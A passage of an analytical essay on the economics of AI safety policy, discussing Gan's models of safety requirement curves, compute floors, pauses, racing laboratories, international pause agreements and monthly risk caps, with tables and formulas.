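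Gan's own scenario is close to the straight line. The table applies the formulas with the paper's illustrative limit of 0.0492 a month.

| Capability | Month reached at full speed | Unprotected state hazard per month | S needed | S at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 15.1 | 0.195 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| 0.75 | 17.0 | 0.793 | 2.78 | 1.46 |
| 1.00 | 18.0 | 2.82 | 4.05 | 1.55 |

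Once the requirement rises above zero, each quarter of the capability range adds a similar amount, 1.40 and then 1.27. But the requirement rises very steeply over time, because the last quarter of the range takes only one month. To keep up during that month, the laboratory would have to learn about fifteen times as fast as usual. It can avoid this only by building the knowledge earlier or by taking longer to cover that quarter.

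The formula also makes a steeply convex requirement look rather strange. In the earlier example, R = C², the requirement is 64 units at C = 8. If those are units of S, the unprotected hazard must be e⁶⁴ times the limit, or about 6 × 10²⁷ times. Danger could hardly grow that much in any meaningful sense, since a hazard of 100 a month already means catastrophe within hours. A requirement that stays convex over a wide range would more plausibly come from safety research losing its effect on later models.

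### Two ways to reserve compute

A government could reserve compute for safety by setting *compute floors*, which are minimum shares for customers and for published safety research, with the rest left for capability research. The AI Futures Project's example is 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety. In Gan's baseline, safety still gets 25 percent and capability research gets 7.7 percent, which stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. The extra year uses up the whole *lead*, which is how long a developer can delay before a rival catches up.

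A *safety floor* also reserves a share of compute for safety research, but the whole share comes from compute that would otherwise serve customers. Capability research continues as before, so no model is delayed.

Gan's companion paper on compute allocation reports that Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in one week of 2026. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

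Gan tested both rules in ten versions of the model, adjusting the compute floors each time to use exactly a year of lead. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of catastrophe fell from its starting point of 75 percent.

| Version | Compute floors | Safety floor |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.6 | 29.1 |
| Research a quarter as productive | 15.3 | 7.4 |
| Research half as productive | 34.7 | 14.9 |
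| Research 1.5 times as productive | 68.1 | 41.0 |
| Productivity triples as capability rises | 63.2 | 35.9 |
| Only half of knowledge carries over to the final model | 47.2 | 21.3 |
| Research output grows with total compute | 70.9 | 43.7 |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | 58.6 | 27.7 |
| A quarter of the danger comes after takeoff | 60.3 | 30.2 |
| The final model's state hazard persists after takeoff | 64.3 | 32.9 |

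Both rules help in every version, but compute floors help roughly twice as much because they add a year of learning as well as a larger safety share. When research is a quarter as productive, the chance of catastrophe is still 60 percent with compute floors.

Gan also simulated a much heavier commitment, with half of all compute in safety research and 8 percent in capability research. This allocation lowered the probability in all ten versions. Customers lost up to 45 percent of their services over two years but only about 5 percent over five years, because full-speed services resume after the takeoff period, when far more compute is available.

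These versions are a weaker test of the requirement curve than they might seem. They vary how research works, but in each one Gan rescales the hazard parameters h and k so that full speed still ends in catastrophe 75 percent of the time. Less productive research builds less protection, so the models must be less dangerous to keep the probability at 75 percent. The "quarter as productive" row therefore combines weaker research with less dangerous models. If h and k stay at their baseline values, the probability of catastrophe at full speed rises to 97.9 percent.

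A more general argument applies to the safety floor. The floor doesn't change any model's arrival date, so on every date the laboratory faces the same h and k as it would without the floor and has at least as much knowledge. The hazard therefore can't be higher, whether the requirement is fixed, proportional or convex. The argument assumes that safety work doesn't speed up capability research, although the version with a modest speed-up still shows a large benefit.

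The size of that benefit depends on the curve. Cutting the cumulative hazard by a fifth lowers the probability of catastrophe by 8 points if it starts at 75 percent, by 2.4 points if it starts at 97.9 percent, and by 1 point if it starts at 5 percent. Customers pay the same price in all three cases. If the curve is fixed and little danger remains, they could reasonably object that the floor costs more than it is worth.

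### When slower development adds risk

Compute floors have no such guarantee, because they slow development. Gan's Proposition 7 shows that in the extreme case where safety research produces nothing, any constant cut to the capability research share raises the total risk. The laboratory still takes every step to the final model, so the step hazard is unchanged, but it spends longer at each level and accumulates more state hazard. In this case, the baseline floors raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, while a safety floor leaves it unchanged.

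The increase is fairly small because only half of the danger is state hazard and the delay falls mostly on the earlier, safer models. According to the formula for arrival dates, the laboratory initially takes 2.5 times as long to gain each increment of capability, but only about 27 percent longer by the end, because its compute keeps growing.

Floors lower the probability only when there is enough learning. With the full-speed probability again held at 75 percent, floors raise it to 79.6 percent at one hundredth of the baseline productivity and lower it to 59.7 percent at a quarter of the baseline. The break-even point lies somewhere between those two levels.

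That break-even point depends on the requirement curve, which the ten versions don't show. Under the simplest fixed requirement, all the danger is a constant state hazard that ends with the takeoff period. In that case, the formulas imply that floors reduce cumulative hazard by 23 percent at the baseline productivity, make almost no difference at half of it, and increase cumulative hazard by 25 percent at a quarter of it. At that same quarter productivity, the same rule cuts risk substantially in Gan's rising-hazard scenario. The results differ because an extra year of learning protects against most of the danger when it is concentrated at the end, whereas much of a constant danger arrives before the learning has had time to help.

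Compute floors are therefore a fragile strategy, but the result for the flat case depends on the danger disappearing when takeoff ends. If a constant state hazard continues indefinitely, finishing takeoff sooner doesn't escape it, and the additional safety knowledge lowers it at every date.

### Who should give up the compute, and when

Gan's companion paper compares customers and capability research as sources of extra safety compute. It allows customers to lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of services at the average rate. If safety gets a constant share of compute, accepting this loss allows that share to be 14.8 percent instead of 5, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent.

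Using the same budget early works better. A laboratory that puts 25.8 percent of its compute into safety until capability reaches 0.3, then returns to 5 percent, lowers the probability to 52.1 percent. Safety knowledge gained early protects against nearly everything that follows. Customers also give up little, because there is less compute early on and the models are worse.

Moving a unit of compute to safety research reduces hazard 25 percent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, because new models then arrive later, when the laboratory knows more. If safety research is less than about 16 percent as productive as in the baseline, the longer exposure outweighs the additional learning, and taking compute from customers reduces hazard more.

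But a delay also postpones the benefits of the finished system, including the compute freed from capability research. If most of that compute could serve customers immediately, delaying gives up more value than taking the extra safety compute from customers during takeoff. In the baseline, this is true if customers would receive more than 63.5 percent of all compute afterwards.

This answer depends on a laboratory's current spending. If capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, a small cut causes little delay and research becomes the better source of compute. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

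A regulator would have to fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan examines this with minimax regret across 13 versions of the safety technology, measuring regret as the extra probability of catastrophe compared with an informed choice. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, not knowing the technology adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe at the 11.5 percent budget. The share that suits productive research is also nearly the best for unproductive research.

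The largest regret, 5.9 points if all the freed compute can serve customers, comes from versions where safety work also advances capability. Such work shortens the delay, so a regulator who knew about it could choose a larger safety share. Learning in advance whether safety work advances capability would remove this regret entirely, whereas learning only whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. This result helps show what to measure, but it covers only constant shares chosen from a grid and versions where research is productive enough to be worth doing.

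### What the economic models say about spending

Jones uses the 2025 model described earlier to find when another dollar of safety spending stops being worthwhile. A requirement curve instead starts with an acceptable risk and gives the effort needed to reach it. In his model, each unit of spending removes the same share of the remaining removable risk, so the first unit does the most good and society should stop at some point. Doubling the value at stake justifies only enough extra spending to halve the remaining removable risk. If the stakes are low enough, or the research weak enough, even the first unit isn't worth buying.

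People who agree that safety research works can still disagree about its budget, because they may differ on the value at stake or on how much risk research can remove. Gan notes that Jones asks, on the last page, whether a tax on the chips used for AI should fund the work.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026), in an updated version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, find that faster technological development can lower cumulative risk when staying at the current level of technology is dangerous. Proposition 7 uses the same accounting. Gan points out that their model treats technology as one quantity that can move faster or slower, while moving compute from capability to safety changes the direction of development. An argument against slowing all research therefore doesn't count against a safety floor.

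The models also differ on timing. In earlier growth models by Jones and Aschenbrenner, the best share to spend on safety can rise as society becomes richer. In Gan's model, safety spending falls relative to customer use. Gan traces the difference to three assumptions: services count equally at every date apart from a small discount, danger ends with the takeoff period, and safety learning depends on the share of compute it receives rather than the amount. If the compute-dependent part of safety research instead grows with the square root of total compute, one of the main reasons for spending early disappears.

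### Research that lasts and research that fades

All of this assumes that safety knowledge stays useful for later models. Some results may, such as a reliable general method for finding out what goals a model has. Others apply to only one generation of models. For example, developers might have to rebuild a filter trained on a particular model's mistakes for the next generation.

Gan represents the second kind by letting knowledge fade as capability rises:

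growth of S per month = σ × y(s) − d × pace × S

With d = ln 2, half of the initial knowledge survives the whole takeoff period. The formula implies that when knowledge fades, maintaining a fixed level of protection takes a steadily growing total amount of research, though Gan doesn't draw this out. Suppose a laboratory needs S = 4 at every capability level. If knowledge lasts, the laboratory does 4 units of research and stops. If knowledge fades at this rate, it must also do about 2.8 units of replacement research over the takeoff period, spread evenly across the capability range.

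A proportional requirement also becomes convex when knowledge fades. If the laboratory needs S = 4F and its knowledge lasts, it must do 2 units of research in each half of the capability range. If its knowledge fades, it must do 2.3 units in the first half and 3.0 in the second, because it has more old knowledge to replace. Fading knowledge is a much more ordinary reason for a convex requirement than danger growing by 27 orders of magnitude.

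Early safety research also helps less if the knowledge it produces fades. In Gan's simulations, a plan that begins with a year of pure safety research can stay within the risk limit and the lead if research is at least 69 percent as productive as in the baseline. If half of the knowledge fades, research must be at least 107 percent as productive.

Whether to aim for a lasting solution depends on the resources it requires and how long it would work. Suppose a general solution takes the same resources as five rounds of repair, with one round needed per generation of models, and each new generation has a 20 percent chance of permanently breaking it. On average it covers five generations, counting the current one, so the two approaches require equal resources. If the chance is 10 percent, the general solution covers ten generations on average and is clearly better. At 50 percent it covers only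 two, and repair is much better.

The rate at which safety techniques stop working as models become more capable is currently a guess. Developers could learn something about it by testing old techniques on new models and recording how many still work, though this would not reveal an abrupt break at some higher capability. Gan likewise concludes that measuring how much research reduces hazard, and how well it carries over to stronger models, would make safety promises easier to keep.

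### When reserved compute fails to buy safety

Gan's laboratory follows the rule and does useful safety work with its allocation, but a real laboratory may not. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes better safety techniques, which give more protection for the same sacrifice, from a larger safety budget, which means sacrificing more. Both help if the developer shares the concerns of the people asking for safety and is merely rushed. Such a developer will choose the measures that remove the most risk for a given sacrifice.

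A developer trying to satisfy regulators, critics or its own staff will choose the easiest measures that satisfy them. Redwood Research warns that such a developer may put its effort into safety theatre or unrelated problems. A compute floor is vulnerable to this because the regulator can see how much compute a project uses but not how much it reduces danger. Gan accepts that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research. Requiring publication helps with checking, but a laboratory can still meet a 25 percent floor by running and publishing many irrelevant experiments.

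If reserved compute produces nothing useful, a safety floor reduces customer services for no benefit. Compute floors are worse because, by Proposition 7, this is exactly when they increase risk.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that competition can make even good safety research raise the probability of catastrophe. Without strong policy work, new safety measures slow down the cautious laboratories that adopt them, and reckless laboratories that ignore them move ahead. Because more capable laboratories also improve faster, the leader is then more likely to be reckless.

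The argument is plausible for measures that require many resources, but it depends on adoption causing a real slowdown. A cautious laboratory loses little by adopting a technique that requires few resources, and it may even benefit if customers value reliability. The conclusion also depends on governance being weak, so it supports requiring every laboratory to adopt the measures at least as much as it supports doing less research.

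Giving laboratories more general resources is a less reliable way to lower risk than reducing the resources that safety requires. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, more resources per firm always bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, but they can raise or lower the risk of doom once it arrives, depending on the size of the market. The effect on risk changes sign at the point where firms begin to race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off.

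### Can automated safety research keep up?

If AI systems take over safety research, its productivity could rise enormously. But they will also speed up capability research, so the net effect depends on which speeds up more. Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues in *AI safety tax dynamics* that automating capability research first would raise the safety tax, while automating safety research first would lower it.

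He thinks the gap could be widest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Before then, people automate each field at human speed, so no field gets very far ahead. Strongly superintelligent systems could probably automate every kind of research. In between, AI might be superhuman in some fields and still poor in others. He acknowledges that this part of the argument is symmetric, and that safety could just as well end up ahead.

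Cotton-Barratt gives two reasons for expecting capability research to be automated before safety research. First, developers can score capability with clear metrics, which makes it easier to train a system to improve it, while good safety work may have no comparable score. Second, recognising which directions are safer may take a kind of philosophical competence that capability research seems less likely to need. He expects both disadvantages to shrink as AI approaches strong superintelligence.

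In a reply to the post, Will Aldred doubted that the second would shrink by itself. He put the chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default at only 30 or 40 percent, even if it was trying to do what its users wanted. His evidence was that o1, then OpenAI's leading model, had improved far more on questions with clear answers than on free-form writing. Cotton-Barratt answered that safety work needs only a weaker competence, the ability to reason well about questions that have factual answers nobody can yet test. Developers could train for it in artificial settings where they know the answer. That seems right, but a system could pass in those settings and still fail on the real question, where developers couldn't check its answer.

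Gan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic and argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan comments that this does not give regulators a number they can rely on. In the baseline model, self-improvement makes capability research ten times as fast but leaves safety productivity constant, which is a pessimistic assumption. If safety productivity triples instead, the benefit of compute floors rises from 58.6 to 63.2 points.

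The hazard formula gives a rough test of whether automation is enough. To keep up, a laboratory must gain as much S per unit of capability as the slope of the requirement curve. If AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, the S gained per unit of capability doesn't change. Equal automation is therefore enough on a proportional curve and more than enough on a fixed one. On the convex curve R = C², the slope doubles whenever capability doubles, so safety research must also become twice as productive relative to capability research.

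A laboratory could make up some of the difference by moving more compute into safety research. But with Gan's diminishing returns, even using all its compute for safety would make learning only 2.7 times as fast. If the laboratory starts out just keeping up and automation stays equal, it runs out of compute to move before capability has doubled one and a half times. It would have to let capability research slow down long before that.

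## Pauses and slowdowns

A laboratory that has no more compute to move into safety research can still gain time by stopping or slowing its capability research. Safety knowledge then builds up before stronger models arrive. But existing models stay in use during a pause, and rivals may not stop.

### What a month's pause is worth

Gan uses the earlier model of a single laboratory to work out when an extra month of pause lowers the total risk. Suppose the laboratory pauses and then follows the same path as before, only later. Let m be the safety knowledge it gains in a month of pause, A the total hazard from the start of the pause to the end of the takeoff period, and w the hazard during the pause, which is only the current model's state hazard.

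Each month of pause adds w to the cumulative hazard. The new knowledge lowers every later hazard by a fraction of about m, which saves m × A. The net saving per month is:

v = mA − w

At the start of Gan's takeoff period, A is 1.386, a cumulative hazard equivalent to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If safety research keeps its usual 5 percent of compute, m is 0.086 and w is 0.002. The first month therefore saves 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117.

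In Gan's exact formula, a 12-month pause reduces hazard by 0.875, which is 7.48 times the reduction from a one-month pause. It can't be 12 times as much because that would exceed the total hazard. The resulting 40 percent probability of catastrophe is the figure Gan used to set safety productivity, so it isn't evidence that pauses work.

A one-month pause is worth less later on, because by then the current model is more dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. Its value turns negative at month 15.9, about two months before the end.

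A pause helps only if m is larger than w/A, which depends on the requirement curve. In Gan's scenario, most of the danger comes late, so w/A is just 0.0017 at the start. A pause then would help even if research were 2 percent as productive as in the baseline. On the simplest fixed curve, where a constant state hazard ends with the takeoff period, w/A is 0.109. Learning at the usual rate is too slow to reach that threshold, so whether a pause helps depends on how the laboratory uses the freed compute.

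| During the pause | m | v at the start, Gan's scenario | v turns negative | Cumulative hazard, fixed curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute serves customers | 0.043 | 0.057 | month 14.8 | +49% |
| Safety keeps its 5 percent | 0.086 | 0.117 | month 15.9 | +10% |
| Freed compute goes to safety | 0.186 | 0.255 | month 16.7 | −39% |

The last column applies Gan's formulas to a 12-month pause at the start, with compute growing throughout. On this curve, even the pause that moves compute to safety merely breaks even when research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, and it does harm when productivity is lower. This makes it fragile, though less so than compute floors, which break even at about half the baseline productivity.

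### Three ways to use a year of delay

Gan also tests a *research-model lag*, which requires a laboratory to use an older AI model for capability research. The AI Futures Project suggests a lag of nine months. The table compares this rule with two kinds of pause in the ten versions of the model from the previous section. Each rule uses a full year of lead, and each pause starts at its best date. The figures show how many percentage points the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent.

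| Version | Pause, freed compute to safety | Pause, all compute to customers | Research-model lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.8 | 12.3 | 6.8 |
| Research a quarter as productive | 20.8 | 6.4 | −12.1 |
| Research half as productive | 35.0 | 8.2 | −6.4 |
| Research 1.5 times as productive | 65.5 | 16.7 | 20.3 |
| Productivity triples as capability rises | 55.3 | 13.4 | 18.9 |
| Only half of knowledge carries over | 41.9 | 9.5 | −0.1 |
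| Research output grows with total compute | 67.8 | 16.6 | 36.0 |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | 48.7 | 12.3 | 6.8 |
| A quarter of the danger comes after takeoff | 54.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| The final model's state hazard persists | 55.5 | 11.8 | 29.8 |

Both pauses help in every version, but the one that funds safety research helps three to five times as much as the one in which laboratories only serve customers. The second pause still helps partly because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute. If laboratories learn less than that from models already in use, the second pause would help less.

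The lag raises the risk in three versions because most of the delay it causes comes late. Using an old model slows research most when the frontier has just moved quickly, which in this scenario happens in the last few months. The laboratory then spends extra time with its most dangerous models, when little of the hazard is still to come. The lag works better if late research is especially productive, or if the danger continues after takeoff, so that knowledge gained late can still help protect against it.

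Like the earlier comparison of these versions, the table shows that early pauses hold up under many assumptions about research, but it doesn't show whether they hold up under different safety requirement curves.

### When it pays to wait

Stronger models may make better research tools, and knowledge gained later has less time to become outdated. Both are reasons to postpone a pause, but doing so leaves the earlier models less protected.

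Gan compares starting dates for a 12-month pause that moves the freed compute to safety. In the baseline, the best time to pause is the very start, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 60.2 percentage points. The same is true if research productivity triples over the takeoff period. If half of all knowledge fades instead, the best start is month 2.1, but waiting until then gains only 0.03 points. If productivity triples and half of all knowledge fades, the best start is month 9.2, which lowers the probability by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for pausing at the very start.

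Starting the pause at once therefore has a regret of 3.1 points in the worst of these four cases. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the largest regret is 6.2 points. A regulator who plans to wait takes a different risk. At full speed, the upper half of the capability range goes by in three months, so a slow decision could easily delay the pause past the date when pausing starts to do harm.

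Gan also shows that, if the starting date is given and the same path follows the pause, a medium-length pause is never strictly the best way to reduce total hazard. The laboratory should either not pause or pause for as long as its lead allows.

### If the pause teaches nothing

If safety research produces no knowledge, m is zero and v is −w. With fixed compute, a pause then only adds exposure. But compute in Gan's model quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that restarts with its usual research share initially moves twice as fast as it would have. A 12-month pause at the start delays the final model by only 5.2 months.

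This pause adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while the laboratory waits, but it reduces the hazard accumulated afterwards by 0.201 because the laboratory spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, even though nobody has learned anything. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the probability, and one that starts in month 15 raises it by 7.7 percentage points.

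Letting a laboratory hurry afterwards is an odd reason to recommend a pause, and many people see it as a reason not to pause. A *compute overhang* is computing power that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement expires. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also lists an overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

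The objection is to Gan's assumption that an advance has the same step hazard however quickly the laboratory makes it. Suppose instead that the step hazard grows in proportion to speed. After the 12-month pause, the laboratory crosses every later level at least 35 percent faster than on the full-speed path. Without learning, the step hazard on the full-speed path is 0.693, so the extra speed adds at least 0.245. That is more than the pause's net reduction of 0.173, so the pause raises the risk.

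The overhang matters less if the pause produces knowledge. In the baseline, a year of well-funded safety research cuts the final model's hazard to about a fifth, even after accounting for the shorter time to learn afterwards. A 35 percent increase in step hazard would leave most of that benefit.

A laboratory can also avoid the overhang by restarting more gently. After a year's pause, it needs only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to follow the original path at the original speed. Gan finds that the probability of catastrophe in the baseline is 15 percent with such a restart, compared with 20 percent for a pause that begins six weeks later and ends with the full research share. If the laboratory learns nothing from research, the gentler restart gives up the 4.7-point gain and raises the probability by 0.7 points. This seems a small disadvantage for a strategy that doesn't require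 knowing how speed affects danger.

### Laboratories that race each other

A laboratory that pauses alone may lose customers and influence to its competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories competing for a commercial prize. Each gains from arriving earlier but considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates.

In Gan's model, racing laboratories finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If they all adopted the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and lower the probability to 4.1 percent. The racing speed is an input, because Gan sets the laboratories' sensitivity to the prize so that they put half of their compute into capability research. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why a laboratory would race at that speed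 than for predicting that it will.

At that speed, one more month of delay would remove 0.083 of cumulative hazard. Impatience and disregard for the danger to others explain why a laboratory would refuse a month of delay that removes up to 0.0075, but competition must explain why it would refuse one that removes more. If only one laboratory slows down, its rivals only partly match it, so most of the benefit depends on a rule that binds them all.

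Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, committing themselves to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed and no penalties, and Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in the model. Its audits could still lower risk by increasing safety effort, though probably not enough to replace a common pace. Even requiring every laboratory to put 25 percent of its compute into safety lowers the probability only to 53.6 percent.

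### How long an agreement between countries can last

A common rule inside one country doesn't bind foreign laboratories. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a foreign follower that is six months behind the leader and learns partly by copying it. If the leader took the 69-month path, the follower would overtake it after about 13.6 months.

If the leader halts completely, the follower takes about 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the original six months because copying helps less as the gap closes. The table gives the probability of catastrophe from either country under two assumptions about how the danger ends.

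| Policy | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Each country's danger lasts until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The first column assumes that whoever finishes first can protect everyone, for example by intervening against the other country's systems. Nothing in the model shows that this is possible. Without this assumption, the probability still falls with pauses but stays very high, because the follower does less safety research than the leader.

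The research-model lag works less well when there is a follower. It lowers the danger from the leader's own models from 75 to 68 percent, but raises the global probability from 80 to 87 percent in the version where the first arrival ends the danger. Because the delay comes late, the follower nearly catches up while both countries have very capable models.

A mutual pause can last longer than a unilateral one, but only if each country expects to catch the other cheating in time to respond. Compute grows during the pause, so a secret programme can reach the frozen frontier faster the later it starts. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two. The leader therefore has less time to respond, even though its visible advantage hasn't changed.

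Gan calculates when the agreement stops working by giving each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating when the other country doesn't respond, and 1.0 for an open race. A cheater caught in time also gets 1.0, because the other country restarts development. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

If inspections uncover cheating at a constant monthly rate r, and the other country has W months to respond, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−rW). For that chance to reach 32 percent, r must be at least 0.383/W. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, but monitoring reduces that gain by 27r, so it will accept r no higher than 1.5/27, or 0.0556. An agreement can satisfy both limits only while W is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that after month 18.9.

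Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research makes cooperation safer and more valuable, which extends the date to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring instead extends it to month 31.8. After that, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up, so this version of the game no longer applies. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start.

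These dates depend heavily on the invented payoffs. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement works at the baseline monitoring cost. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the takeoff simulation, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible.

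The calculation also treats a temporary lead as valuable in itself. In the simulation, a follower that starts cheating on the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader still finishes first, at month 39.6, after waiting out the whole pause. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating.

The dates are less certain than the general point that a pause becomes harder to enforce over time, as long as compute keeps growing and monitoring gets no cheaper. This growing difficulty is a problem for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040.

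### Is it better to race?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei argues that slowing capability gains could allow an extra year or two for alignment work, testing and research into what happens inside models. In terms of Gan's formula, he expects m to be large enough for the extra time to be worthwhile. The argument for racing depends mostly on what a rival would do with that time.

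In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing before rejecting it. Its supporters think that AGI could be built soon and that controlling it would give a country a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. They also think that a hostile country with this advantage would be a grave threat, and that rivals are already racing or soon will be. Some add that AGI would bring large benefits, which delay would postpone even if there were no rival.

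Another argument for speed is that alignment researchers need frontier models, both to study and to use as assistants, so a pause would slow safety research along with capability. This is an argument for a small m in early pauses. It would be strong if nearly all safety work required the newest systems, but the count of published research in the opening section suggests that most completed work didn't.

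Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that alignment would not remove every danger. Someone could misuse an obedient AGI, a country that feared losing the race could start a preventive war, and competition could push people to voluntarily hand more and more control to AI. Laws, treaties and institutions have to deal with much of this, and they can't speed up arbitrarily to keep pace with the models.

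They also argue that if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before its successor arrives. That is a good reason to expect less knowledge at each level, but it accounts for only the mA side of Gan's formula. Developing at half the speed also means living with each generation for twice as long, which adds risk if that generation is already dangerous.

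Winning an AI race may bring less power than supporters of racing expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country could need a lead of many capability levels to dominate a rival, and that a country slightly behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. A narrow win might therefore bring little power while still creating most of the danger.

Their own payoffs still favor racing, whatever the other country does. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They accept that racing might be right against an opponent who is certain to race, but rest their case on the possibility of changing the opponent's behavior through cooperation or deterrence. Gan's payoffs have the same order, and in that model restraint is worthwhile only with affordable monitoring and a credible threat to restart.

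A country committed to racing also loses much of the value of its safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much of this work aims to find out whether a model is dangerous, and that the answer is of little use to a developer who can't stop without falling behind.

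## Limits on monthly risk

A government could cap monthly risk and let a laboratory build stronger models as long as its assessed risk stays below the cap. A pause, by contrast, ends on a set date whether or not anyone has learned how to make the next model safe. A cap should cause little delay if the safety requirement is fixed and easy to meet, and if the requirement is convex, the delay should grow with the danger. In Gan's simulations, however, a cap's effect on risk varies more than that of any other rule, even though a cap seems to suit every requirement curve.

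The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives the example of a cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. The group starts from its estimate that good regulation could hold the risk of an AI takeover to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. A 40 percent probability is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which works out to 0.95 percent per company per month over three companies and 18 months, or 0.57 percent if the takeoff period lasts 30 months.

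The 1 percent figure reflects what the group thinks one country could achieve alone, and the group would relax it if China sped up. The group admits that 1 percent is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

Independent assessors with employee-level access to each company would estimate its risk for the coming period, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. A company would need a strong *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is safe enough, to go ahead. It could lower its estimated risk by using a safer but less efficient design or by withdrawing a model that misbehaves, neither of which counts in a company's favor under compute floors.

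### Promises that companies make themselves

Several AI companies have a weaker version of this rule. They list capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as skill at hacking, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that has them. The company has to test what its model can do, but it doesn't have to quantify the risk.

Competition has weakened these promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, claims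 that nine of the 12 leading companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them.

A promise to limit monthly risk is easiest to keep on a fixed curve, where the cost of safeguards soon stops rising. On a convex curve, each new model needs much more safety work than the last, so companies have the strongest reason to relax the limit when the danger is greatest. They could try to agree on a common limit, but *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that US antitrust law may treat such a deal as competitors restricting output.

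In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend preparing for public thresholds that mark when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a company crossed one, it would have incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. They aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they favour measures they would have little reason to regret if the danger never appears. A capability threshold is easier to check than a hazard, but whoever sets it has to guess where on the capability scale the danger begins, because nobody knows that part of the requirement curve.

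### How long compliance takes

Gan's model of a single laboratory gives a minimum time for complying with a cap, whatever plan the laboratory follows. By the hazard formula used earlier, finishing below a cap of c takes at least ln[h(1)/c] units of safety knowledge, where h(1) is the final model's unprotected state hazard. Knowledge can't grow faster than some monthly rate g, which the laboratory reaches only by putting all its compute into safety research. The takeoff period T therefore has to satisfy:

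T ≥ ln[h(1)/c] / g

In Gan's scenario, the cap is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The final model's unprotected state hazard is 57 times the industry cap, so the laboratory needs ln 57, or 4.05, units of knowledge. At the baseline productivity it can learn at most 0.236 units a month, so acquiring that knowledge takes at least 17.2 months.

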